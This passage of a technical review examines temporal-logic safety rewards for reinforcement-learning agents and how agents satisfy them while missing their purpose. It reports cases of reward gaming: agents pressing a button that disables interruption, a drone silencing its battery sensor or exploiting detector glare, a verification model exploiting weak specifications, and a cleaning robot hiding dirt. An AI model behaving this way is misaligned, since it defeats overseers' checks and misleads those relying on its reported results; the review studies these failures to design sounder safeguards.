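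Senczyszyn and colleagues present the lack of any need for a formal specification as an advantage of RL-STPA. For H1, a formula would change little. To score the obstacle-avoidance phase, they used the penalty

$$-5 \times \frac{0.25 - d}{0.25} = 20\,(d - 0.25)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle in metres. This is the STL margin for H1 at the current step, multiplied by 20. At 0.10 m, it gives −3.

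Their unsafe control actions would be harder to translate. In one, the agent fails to avoid an obstacle "with sufficient time". The network has no separate "avoid" command, so a designer would have to define which movements count as avoidance and how many seconds are sufficient. In another, the avoidance manoeuvre is too weak. Petzold and von Hanxleden's six formula types cover whether and when a controller gives a command, but not how strong the command is. STL could express strength with a numerical predicate, such as a minimum turning rate. For hazards like H1, the designer could skip the unsafe control actions and put only the separation limit into the reward, leaving the agent to learn how to meet it. This would not work for H2, because the rule itself concerns the order of events.

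Earlier work on STPA for learning systems did not get as close to training. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 studies published from 2015 to 2023. All 31 produced safety requirements, four also produced test cases, and four produced new system architectures. The survey lists none as producing a reward or a trained policy. Twenty-nine of the studies analyzed only the system in operation, leaving out the stage at which a designer writes the reward. Qi and colleagues' extension, DeepSTPA, adds the development process to the control diagram, so an analyst could trace a hazard back to the reward function. They apply it to an emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning.

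### German motorway rules in STL

Traffic law gives designers a list of requirements that lawyers and engineers have already examined. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, trained on three German motorway rules written in STL. One requires a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and another forbids driving faster than traffic in the lanes to the left, with exceptions for congestion. The third is the simplest:

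$$G(\mathit{no\_overtaking\_sign} \to \mathit{in\_rightmost\_lane})$$

The car plans only two seconds ahead, so it may start to overtake a long truck and detect the sign when there is no longer room to move back. It then cannot avoid breaking the rule, even though each plan complied when the planner chose it. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict future reward from the current traffic. The reward combined the rule's robustness, with a weight of 10, and progress along the road, with a weight of 8. The planner uses the network's prediction to choose among physically possible paths.

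The researchers trained on each rule separately for 20,000 steps, using 100 scenarios from recorded German traffic. The recordings contained no signs banning overtaking, so they added one to each scenario. They used a planner that checked the rules directly, without any learning, as the comparison.

With a sign at 300 m, the planner without learning began to give the left lane a lower score at 250 m, and the trained network did so at about 230 m. At 25 m/s, the extra 20 m gives the car 0.8 seconds more to change lanes. Some of this gain may come from better information, because the network received the distance to signs up to 100 m away, while the planner without learning detected them at 50 m.

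Huang and colleagues report no violation rates and support their claim to outperform the other planner only with maps of predicted values and training curves. For the safe-distance rule, the average reward per run fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there. This reward also includes progress, so we can't tell from the fall whether the car kept its distance less often. They also rank the three rules, with safe distance first, but they train on each rule separately and so don't test what happens when the rules conflict.

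### The Highway Code as a reward

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, do report violations. They trained a model that takes a camera image and outputs throttle and steering. They first trained it to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator, then trained it further with a reward based on the UK Highway Code.

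A second model extracts facts from the image, such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian. A program projects the car's motion a short time ahead and checks its speed, its following distance, and whether it slows down when it must give way. The reward starts as the average score over the rules that apply, with +1 for compliance and −1 for a violation, plus a small bonus for compliance. The program then subtracts the squared difference between the chosen action and the automated driver's action. The rules use first-order logic, which can refer to objects and their properties, but they contain no temporal operators. Each check concerns one projected moment, so the method couldn't express H2 without added memory.

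The table gives average scores before the practice stage and after it with the best of three learning methods.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Speed suits the conditions | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Safe following distance | 0.75 | About 0.80 |
| Give way to vulnerable road users | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% before the practice stage to 97.6% after it. Before practice, the model never slowed down when it had to give way, so a safety team that reads only the overall rate could miss a hazard the agent never avoids. The rules also corrected a fault in the demonstrations. On icy roads, the model's compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% after imitation to 100% after practice.

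Following distance improved least. It depends on what the vehicle in front does over several seconds, which a short projection of the car's own motion captures poorly. The test used about 3,600 recorded images, and the model never drove the car. It braked in 38.7% of its straight-driving decisions, compared with about 30% for the other two learning methods. Without a driving test, nobody can tell whether the extra braking prevents collisions or just delays the journey.

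### A fighter jet with STL added after training

Flight control provides a contrasting case. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained a PPO agent to control the throttle of a simulated F-16. The STL formula requires the airspeed $V$ to stay close to a target $V^*$ for the last $W$ seconds of a run of length $T$:

$$G_{[T-W,\,T]}\left(\left|\frac{V - V^*}{V^*}\right| \leq \tau\right)$$

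The formula is used only at run time, through a shield, and is not part of the reward. The agent gets a hand-written reward for small errors and smooth throttle changes, plus a bonus at every step within 5% of the target, which is also the formula's condition in the ordinary test.

The shield uses conformal prediction, a way of deriving error margins from a predictor's past mistakes. It predicts the airspeed for the next six steps, allows for the margin, and looks for a throttle setting with positive robustness in the worst case. A simpler shield, which Beirami and Islam call an STL shield, only limits how fast the throttle can change and doesn't evaluate a formula.

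In the hardest test, the airspeed had to stay within 2% of the target for the last five seconds, despite changed aerodynamics, noisy sensors and a jump in the target. The agent satisfied the formula in 12 of 20 runs without a shield, 15 with the simple shield and 19 with the conformal one. The difference between 15 and 19 could be due to chance. Average robustness was 0.017 with either shield, so it didn't reflect the difference in violations. Beirami and Islam calibrated the error margin under ordinary conditions, so its stated coverage isn't guaranteed in this test. They also didn't train an agent on the formula, so the study doesn't show whether that would have reduced the need for a shield.

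### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, and its record of calls is a trace. "Never delete a file before backing it up" has the same form as H2, repeated for every file $f$:

$$\forall f:\; \neg\mathit{delete}(f)\;W\,\mathit{backup}(f)$$

The closest published case of training on such rules is *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026). Its language adds variables like $f$ to finite-trace temporal logic. Each task has a set of weighted rules about which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. The compliance score is the weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight. The training reward is half compliance, a quarter correctness of the answer and a quarter similarity to a reference run.

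They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 300 tasks with three to seven calls each to tools that do simple arithmetic.

| Test tasks | Compliance, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns absent from training | 0.628, 0.803 | 7.7%, 46.2% |
| Known patterns, unfamiliar tool names | 0.647, 0.772 | 23.1%, 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562, 0.775 | 13.4%, 57.2% |

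The model evidently learned more than a list of tool names. But the other half of the reward also trained it to produce the right sequence and answer, so what it learned can't all be attributed to the temporal rules. Those rules came from reference solutions, not from a hazard analysis, and breaking them caused no harm.

The reward would also be a weak deterrent against a real hazard. If the backup rule carries 5% of the total weight, breaking it lowers the reward by 0.025, while replacing a wrong but correctly formatted answer with a right one raises it by 0.225. An agent that can get the right answer only by deleting before backing up therefore earns more reward by doing so.

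*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses a stricter reward for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It multiplies the task score by 1 if no forbidden event occurred and by 0 otherwise. Forbidden events depend only on the current state and action, so the reward has no explicit rules about order. However, a computer's state often records what happened earlier. If the system can tell whether a backup exists, the reward can forbid deleting without a backup and needs no memory of earlier steps. Asking the user before deleting may leave no such record, so a rule that requires it may need memory. The reward also gives 0 to both a violation and a harmless failure, so an agent that can't finish the task gains nothing by stopping safely instead of committing a violation.

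Two other methods use formal rules in training, but not as an ordinary reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) converts a model's answers into controllers for a simulated car, counts how many specifications each controller satisfies, and trains the model to prefer answers with higher counts. A critical rule adds as much to the count as a minor one. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) adds a term to the training loss based on the estimated probability that the output satisfies an LTLf formula.

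### Checking the rules only at run time

Other recent systems leave the model unchanged and check its calls before they take effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) builds the check into text generation, so the model can back up and produce a different call. Average compliance rose from 37.79% to 100% for agents with open-weight models and from 80.56% to 100% for those with closed models. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks calls that break an LTL rule and tells the agent which call must come first.

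Elkoussy and Perez also tested their rules as a gate on seven larger models. In one version, the gate blocks a call with a warning but lets the agent repeat it. This raised compliance for five models, in one case from 0.789 to 0.961. A stricter version, which ends the run after repeated violations, was the worst setting for four models because the agents had no chance to recover.

A gate that checks each call can't enforce a rule with no deadline, such as "close every opened file eventually" or the loose H3. Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules until the run ends, when a training reward can still take them into account. *MENTOR* can enforce them during the run because its agents finish by making a "done" call, which it blocks while the task is incomplete. This wouldn't work for a drone whose run ends when its battery runs out, because that can't be blocked.

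Elkoussy and Perez trained one model and applied the gate to seven others, so their results don't show whether a trained agent would need the gate less often.

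## Can an agent satisfy the formula and miss its purpose?

An agent can satisfy every formula on a hazard list and still do what the safety team wanted to prevent. The simplest way is to ensure that a rule never applies. The loose version of H3 requires the drone to head for base whenever the battery warning sounds, so a drone whose warning never sounds satisfies it. This is called vacuous satisfaction, in which a formula holds but part of it has no effect on the result. The drone may have managed its battery well, or it may have switched the warning off.

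### Avoiding the warning or silencing it

Suppose the drone can turn off its battery sensor, after which *low* stays false whatever the charge.

| Flight | What the drone does | *low* | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Gets a warning and heads for base | True | Satisfied |
| D | Takes a short route and lands with 35% charge | Never true | Satisfied |
| E | Turns the sensor off at 25% charge, delivers, and loses power on the way home | Never true | Satisfied |

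Flights D and E can produce identical traces, so no formula over the drone's five propositions can accept one and reject the other.

A larger penalty for violating H3 doesn't help either. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 1, and the warning would sound before the delivery in 20% of flights. A drone that always obeys the warning averages 0.8. If it turns the sensor off instead, and a quarter of the flights that would have triggered the warning lose power before the delivery, it averages 0.95. Neither drone incurs the penalty, so its size makes no difference. If the obedient drone sometimes responds too late and does incur the penalty, a larger one increases the advantage of turning off the sensor.

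The designer can remove the off switch, or add a proposition *sensing* and the rule $G\,\mathit{sensing}$. In a simulator, the designer can also define *low* using the true charge, so that flight E violates H3. The entry then refers to actual conditions, as the *STPA Handbook* requires.

Bacchiani tested a similar case in Safe Interruptibility, a published grid world where a supervisor may interrupt the agent and a button disables the interruption. Agents trained only on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. Agents rewarded for satisfying "reach the goal and never press the button" avoided it in all 50. They satisfied the full formula only half the time, which is the highest rate the environment's randomness allows. A rule such as "whenever interrupted, stop" would not have worked as well, because an agent that presses the button is never interrupted and so satisfies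 the rule vacuously.

### Testing whether a clause did any work

Bacchiani's main example uses FrozenLake, a standard grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Two squares have the labels *act* and *reset*, and the formula requires a visit to *reset* after any visit to *act*:

$$F\,\mathit{goal} \wedge G\,\neg\mathit{hole} \wedge G(\mathit{act} \to F\,\mathit{reset})$$

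Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses *act* and later *reset*, while the other avoids *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same return.

The strengthening test distinguishes the two paths by checking whether each would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. Replacing *reset* with *false* turns the last clause into $G\,\neg\mathit{act}$. The path that avoids *act* still satisfies the new formula, so *reset* was irrelevant to that path, but the other path violates it, so *reset* was relevant there. In general, the test replaces one occurrence of a proposition with *true* or *false*, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. Researchers in model checking developed such tests for fixed systems from the 1990s onwards, and Bacchiani applies them to trained policies.

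For the drone's list, the test gives these results.

| Entry | Replacement | New formula | Relevant in which successful flights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | *near* becomes *true* | Impossible to satisfy | All |
| H2 | *clear* becomes *false* | $G\,\neg\mathit{release}$ | Those with a release |
| Loose H3 | *home* becomes *false* | $G\,\neg\mathit{low}$ | Those with a warning |

The test correctly shows that H2 and H3 are idle for a drone that stays on its charger. It is no use for H1, because *near* counts as relevant even if the drone never takes off. Bacchiani uses the label "root-necessary" for occurrences that a formula always needs, and treats them only as sanity checks.

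A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs in which the tested part did no work:

$$V(\pi) = 1 - P_\pi(\text{part relevant} \mid \text{formula satisfied})$$

Suppose the warning sounds in 40 of 1,000 flights and the drone heads for base in 30 of those 40. It satisfies H3 in 990 flights, or 99%, even though it fails to head for base in a quarter of the flights with a warning. The vacuity score is $1 - 30/990$, or 0.97, because 960 of the 990 successes come from flights without a warning.

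### When the environment leaves no choice

A high vacuity score may be due to the environment rather than the agent. If every delivery is so short that the battery can't fall below 20%, H3 is vacuous under any policy. Bacchiani therefore calculates an environmental floor, the lowest vacuity score that any policy can reach while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. The floor is 1 for these short deliveries. If some policy can receive a warning on every flight and respond to it, the floor is 0, and a score of 0.97 reflects the policy the agent learned.

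In FrozenLake, the floor for *reset* is 0. Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards and compared each policy's vacuity score with the average score of other policies that had similar satisfaction rates and returns.

| Reward | Average difference in vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end if the run satisfies the formula | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| The same, with potential-based shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |
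| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |

The choice of reward therefore affected how often agents avoided the clause, even among equally successful policies. The pattern held when Bacchiani changed the reward's size and the learning algorithm, but it comes from a single small grid.

Bacchiani advises designers to prefer the policy that exercises the clause, and to add tests that force its trigger condition to occur. These tests suit a hazard list well. For example, a safety team can start test flights at 19% charge and count how often the drone turns for base. But preferring the policy that exercises the clause could be a mistake for H3, because it would favour a drone that runs its battery down over one that lands with plenty of charge left.

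### Six explanations for a satisfaction rate

Bacchiani sorts results into six regimes, which a satisfaction rate and a return don't distinguish.

| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use a clause to different degrees, depending on the reward | *reset* in FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The clause has the same role under every reward | In a taxi task, every policy avoided the maintenance trigger |
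| Attenuation | The clause's role varies, but not because of the reward | In an office task, agents fetched coffee or mail first about equally often under each reward |
| Trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | The interruption button |
| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards fail to produce a satisfying policy reliably | In a grid with coloured targets, shaping succeeded in 28 of 28 runs and the other rewards in none |
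| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining is not a valid test | Most clauses in published specifications |

The invariance label needs careful interpretation because Bacchiani treats it as a sign that the environment fixes the clause's role, but also assigns it when all three rewards merely produce the same behaviour. In one office map, every policy avoided the fragile decorations because going around them had no disadvantage. The environment did not force this avoidance, so a different learner or a slightly longer detour might have changed the result.

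All six labels also depend on small environments, where Bacchiani can compute satisfaction rates and floors exactly from a complete model. For a real drone, a team could estimate the vacuity score from recorded flights, but the floor would be much harder to find.

### Why removing a clause may show nothing

To find out whether H3 influenced training, a designer might delete it, retrain the drone and compare the two policies. Bacchiani proved that this comparison can be uninformative. Let $\varphi_{\text{strong}}$ be the full list and $\varphi_{\text{weak}}$ the list without H3. If some policy satisfies the full list with probability 1, that policy is optimal for both:

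1. Every trace that satisfies $\varphi_{\text{strong}}$ also satisfies $\varphi_{\text{weak}}$, so the policy satisfies both with probability 1.
2. The reward is a fixed amount for each run that satisfies the formula, so no policy can earn more under either list.
3. Bacchiani's shaping gives every successful run the same final potential and every failed run a lower one. The return becomes $c + k\,P_\pi(\varphi)$ with $k > 0$, which ranks policies in the same order as before.

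If the drone answers every warning after both rounds of training, H3 may have been unnecessary, or the second round may have found a compliant policy by chance. But if the drone trained without H3 ignores warnings, the comparison is informative, because that policy would not have been optimal under the full list. The theorem also doesn't apply if gusts make certain success impossible, or if the reward includes other terms, such as a bonus for speed.

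Different changes to part of a clause can also have the same effect. In H3, replacing *home* with *true* and replacing *low* with *false* both make the whole entry true, so retraining can't show which part mattered. Bacchiani screened 173 published specifications for such problems. Of 4,526 subformula occurrences, 3,482 had this kind of collision and 1,297 were root-necessary. At least 884 had both problems, and only 631, or 14%, passed every check. A safety team that only wants to test an entry as a whole can ignore collisions within it, but the theorem still matters.

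Bacchiani also ran a comparison that the theorem doesn't cover. One reward required a visit to *act* and the other forbade it, so no policy could be optimal for both. After 50 training runs with each, the two groups of policies clearly differed. This shows the method can detect an effect, though opposite goals are an easy case.

### Making the environment break its promise

A related fault occurs in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs a controller directly from a formula, without training. The formula usually has the form "assumption implies guarantee", which is also true when the assumption is false. The controller can therefore satisfy the formula by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

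Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a six-cell maze. The controlled robot must keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two. A standard synthesis tool produced a controller that moves its robot into one of the other robot's corners and keeps it there. The other robot can no longer fulfil the assumption, so the controller satisfies the formula even though its own robot stops visiting its corners. The standard algorithm found a blocking strategy in all five mazes of different sizes. Maoz and Ringert, in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that they commonly allowed the controller to make the assumptions fail.

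The same fault can appear in a hazard reward. Suppose a designer writes "if the battery sensor stays on, the drone never runs flat", or $G\,\mathit{sensing} \to G\,\neg\mathit{flat}$. A drone can satisfy this formula by turning off the sensor and flying until it runs flat and falls.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Finding the fault first.** *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a tool that shows the user where a controller could force the environment to break its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert's tool finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible.
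- **Judging the order of violations.** Under a stricter reading of the implication, the controller must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. A drone that turns off its sensor before running flat would still escape, because the assumption fails first. According to Bloem and colleagues, this reading also fails when the controller only has to act "eventually", because no particular step then violates the guarantee.
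- **Using assumptions the controller can't break.** The designer checks that the environment could fulfil its assumptions whatever the controller did. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong.
- **Keeping the assumption possible.** Majumdar and colleagues require that, at every point, the environment still has some way to fulfil its assumptions. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, likewise construct controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding.

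The last repair is hard to turn into a reward because, as Majumdar and colleagues show, its condition is not a property of individual traces. If the other robot never reaches its corner, the trace may not show whether it was blocked or chose not to go. A reward machine reads only the trace, so it can't check the condition directly. The condition also assumes a very flexible environment. If the other robot has to recharge first, it may be unable to use a route that is open in the model.

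A designer can more easily change what each outcome earns. Bloem and colleagues compare several scoring schemes, including these two.

| Outcome | Plain implication | Cooperative scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor off, drone runs flat | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor on, drone runs flat | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sensor off, drone doesn't run flat | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sensor on, drone doesn't run flat | 1 | 1 |

Under the cooperative scheme, turning off the sensor always lowers the score if the rest of the outcome stays the same. Bloem and colleagues intend the numbers only as a ranking, but a reinforcement learner would also respond to their size. The drone would still turn off the sensor if doing so reduced its chance of running flat by enough.

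### Weak specifications in program verification

Language models trained to write verified programs have exploited weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The model received a reward of 1 for a program that passed verification and 0.1 for one that only compiled. It received no reward if checks found that it had changed the specification or disabled the verifier. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

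Tan then inspected the model's answers to five of those problems and found that some of the gain came from faulty specifications. One problem's specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned zero every time. Another problem was to find the remaining area of a farm, but its specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function. The checks caught neither case because the model had left the specification unchanged.

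Tan next used another language model to filter out the easiest tasks and those with unfaithful or leaky specifications. A new training run on the remaining tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from the earlier run doesn't measure how much of that run's reward came from gaming, because the new tasks were also harder, came from more sources and used a different answer format.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the reverse task, writing a specification for an existing program. A specification that requires nothing always passes verification. Without an extra rule, it would earn 0.5, more than the 0.2 for a meaningful attempt that compiled but failed verification. *SpecRL* therefore gives zero to trivial specifications, such as one whose only requirement on the output is "true" or one that excludes every input.

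That rule catches only the most obvious cases, so half the maximum reward depends on negative tests. Each test pairs an input with an output that the program can't produce and the specification should reject. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, one test pairs the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the output 100. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element would wrongly accept 100.

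When Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the negative tests, its specifications rejected 19% of wrong outputs on average, compared with 22% when the tests were included. When they instead removed the reward for passing verification, the average rose to 29%, but the model produced fewer verifiable specifications than it had before reinforcement learning. It had learned to write strict specifications that the programs often couldn't be shown to meet.

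### What carries over to hazard rewards

Tan's main finding applies directly to a hazard list, since preventing an agent from editing a formula doesn't help if the formula is too weak. Negative tests also apply, as forbidden traces like those used earlier to check the formulas for H2.

The ban on trivial specifications only partly applies to hazard rewards. A program's specification should usually determine its output, but a safety rule should permit many kinds of behaviour, including staying on the charger. So H1, H2 and H3 aren't necessarily badly written just because an idle drone satisfies them. A leaked answer is also harmless in a hazard reward. For example, a drone that uses a ready-made routine to return to base after every warning has done what H3 requires.

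Program verification also covers every permitted input, so a program can't pass by avoiding the difficult ones. A drone's reward depends only on the flights it makes, and the drone influences which situations arise in them. The closest equivalent in Dafny is a specification that excludes every input, which another program can detect by reading the text. Turning off a drone's battery sensor doesn't change the text of H3, so the designer has to look for the fault in the drone's behaviour.

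## What if the hazard detector is wrong or can be fooled?

A reward machine's guarantees hold for the trace the detector reports, which may differ from what happened. After a single false report that the drop zone is clear, the drone is permitted to release its parcel at any point in the rest of the flight. Designers can estimate random errors and partly correct for them. But an agent rewarded based on the detector's reports may also learn to cause errors, in which case a low error rate in testing offers little protection.

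### What the proofs assume

The proofs for the product process take the machine's next state from the true label, $L(s, a, s')$. A real drone has only a detector. If the designer puts the detector's output in place of $L$, an optimal policy is optimal for the reported trace. For any policy $\pi$, the true and reported satisfaction probabilities can differ by as much as the chance that the two traces get different verdicts:

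$$|P_\pi(\text{true trace satisfies } \varphi) - P_\pi(\text{reported trace satisfies } \varphi)| \leq P_\pi(\text{verdicts differ})$$

*Do It for HER* (2026) points out that designers must implement the labelling function separately from the formula, so checking the formula does not test the detector. Krug and Neider's symbolic machines need no labels, but a faulty distance reading would still trigger the wrong transition.

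### One false label

Suppose glare on the lens makes the detector report *clear* at the start of flight B, when the drop zone is out of view.

| Step | What happens | Reported label | H2 monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m up, zone out of view | {*clear*} (false) | Waiting → satisfied |
| 2 | 2 m up, no view of the zone | {} | Satisfied |
| 3 | Parcel released | {*release*} | Satisfied |

The drone has broken H2, but it gets a reward of 1 instead of losing 10. No later label can correct the mistake, because no transition leaves "satisfied". Missing a clear view does less harm, because the monitor stays in "waiting" and the drone can look again.

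With a 1% chance of a false *clear* at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Keeping this below 1% requires a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000 per step. H1 is less sensitive to false positives when the machine penalizes every step labeled *near*, because a false *near* then adds one penalty and has no further effect. For H3, a false *home* cancels an unanswered warning.

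Rare events make detections even less trustworthy. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of a grid with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is a coffee machine and when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a detection is correct is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 2/108}{0.99 \times 2/108 + 0.01 \times 106/108} \approx 0.65$$

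For the single office on the same grid, it is only 48%.

### Inferring the machine's state

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied an agent that never sees the true labels but can consult an imperfect detector. The agent receives the true rewards during training but not afterwards. They proved that this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees observations instead of the full state. The hidden state consists of the environment state and the machine state.

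They also proved that the choice of detector doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, because the detector works from a history the agent already has. A good detector only makes that behaviour easier to learn. This result holds only if the agent is trained on the true rewards. If the detector also computes the reward, its errors become part of the objective.

They compared three ways to infer the machine's state:

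- **Naive:** take the detector's best guess at each step and move the machine as if it were certain.
- **Independent belief updating:** keep a probability for each machine state, and treat the detector's errors at different steps as independent.
- **Temporal dependency modelling:** train a model to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history.

The table gives the typical behaviour of the trained agents in three small worlds.

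| Method | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Delivers worthless pyrite | Reverses through red lights | Does the chores |
| Independent updating | Digs repeatedly in one place | Waits for green | Stays outside |
| Temporal dependency modelling | Digs in several places | Waits for green | Does the chores |

The naive miner digs at a square it believes has a 60% chance of containing gold, treats the gold as certain and leaves. The naive driver can't see the light when reversing. Because the light is red less than half the time, the method always infers that no violation has occurred.

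Treating each reading as independent evidence fails when the same error repeats. If a square has a 30% chance of holding gold, the agent's belief in gold after $k$ digs is $1 - 0.7^k$, or 97% after ten, although digging again in the same place reveals nothing new. In the kitchen example, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. While the agent stays outside, its belief that a given chore is done rises to $1 - (2/3)^t$ after $t$ steps, so it gains nothing by going in.

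The drone could make the same mistake with H2. With a reward of 1 for a permitted release and a loss of 10 for a forbidden one, releasing the parcel has a higher expected reward than carrying it away once the probability of "satisfied" exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose a blurred image has a 10% chance of showing a clear zone. If the drone hovers in front of the same image for 23 steps and treats each step as independent evidence, its belief rises to $1 - 0.9^{23}$, just above 91%, although the true probability is still 10%.

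Independent updating also can't lower the probability of "satisfied" when later evidence contradicts it. Suppose a hazy image gives a 50% chance that the zone is clear, and a sharper image then shows a van that must have been there all along. The probability of "satisfied" should fall to zero, but it stays at 50% or more because the machine has no transition out of that state. Li and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that the method can fail even with the best possible detector.

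Temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as an agent with the true labels in these three worlds and in a fourth, where a robot had to touch coloured pillars. Recurrent networks that did not use the machine's structure made little progress. But outside the gold mine, the predictor needed 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states. Li and colleagues warn that the predictor may perform poorly on transitions that rarely occur in the data. In a hazard list, those rare transitions include the violations.

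### Learning the labels

Some methods learn the detector from the rewards. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) assumes that the agent knows the formula but not which observations correspond to its symbols. A neural network assigns symbols to observations, and training adjusts the network until the reward machine predicts the observed rewards.

However, the rewards may not determine the labels. In one of Umili and colleagues' tasks, the agent must visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, so a network that swaps the labels for lava and door still predicts every reward correctly. They call such solutions "reasoning shortcuts" and provide an algorithm that finds the ones that remain even with complete data. Incomplete data can add more shortcuts. For example, if the zone was clear in every training flight in which the camera viewed it, a network could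 learn that *clear* means "the camera points down".

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the reward machine as well as the labels. Over five runs per task, their method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks. The gap was widest on tasks with items the agent must always avoid, which they attribute to the immediate penalties for violations. They gave the method the correct number of symbols, which a designer often wouldn't know. For a hazard list, both methods also need a separate way to detect violations during training, or they would have no correct reward to learn from.

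General-purpose vision models can also supply labels. In the traffic-light world, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with no special training, was nearly as useful a detector as a network trained on labelled data. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds vision-grounded reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) use sensors of known accuracy to learn the reward machine's structure. Their program samples several possible traces from each noisy trace, then searches for a simple machine that fits most of the samples. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) extends the method to continuous environments.

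The method's main tests varied the reliability of one or two sensors, so that 80%, 90% or 100% of their detections were correct. The method solved most tasks about as well as an agent with a correct, hand-built reward machine. A learner that ignored the noise did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. Because only two of the 108 squares have coffee machines, a coffee sensor must be right on about 99.5% of steps for 80% of its detections to be correct.

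At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and failed badly with five. According to the paper, this is because the chance of an error-free successful trace falls exponentially with the length of the task.

When every relevant sensor was noisy, the learned machine outperformed the correct one. With the correct machine, the belief that the task was finished grew a little at each step until it could end the episode too early. With the learned machine, that belief grew more slowly. So a machine that is correct for true labels may not be the best one for noisy labels.

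Another test used detectors trained on 1,000 random episodes. The detector for fragile decorations, the hazard in this environment, was the least reliable. Its average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.94 for the coffee detector. Neither the learned nor the correct machine led to optimal behaviour. The method also assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode has ended in success or failure. For H2, someone would have to tell the drone after each flight whether it had actually seen the zone clear.

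### Errors the agent can cause

All these error rates depend on where the agent goes. In the coloured-pillar task, the detectors were least certain at the edge of a pillar's range. Li and colleagues believe the trained robots compensated by driving closer. The reward used the true labels, so the robots benefited from making the detector more accurate.

A reward based on reported labels can have the opposite effect and favor a drone that fools its detector. Suppose people occupy the drop zone on 10% of flights. A drone that checks properly can deliver on the other 90%, for an average reward of 0.9. If glare from one angle always makes the detector report *clear*, a drone that flies to that angle first averages 1.0. As with the drone that turned off its battery sensor, a larger penalty doesn't help. A 1% false-positive rate for *clear* in ordinary test flights is a poor guide to the detector's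 error rate when the drone flies into the glare every time.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents an environment with such an incentive. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The sensor counts squares that don't look dirty, so its score starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of pieces delivered to the bin.

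| Agent | Sensor score | Delivered, out of 4 | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sensor score | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Same, with penalties and demonstrations | 23 | 2 | 0 |

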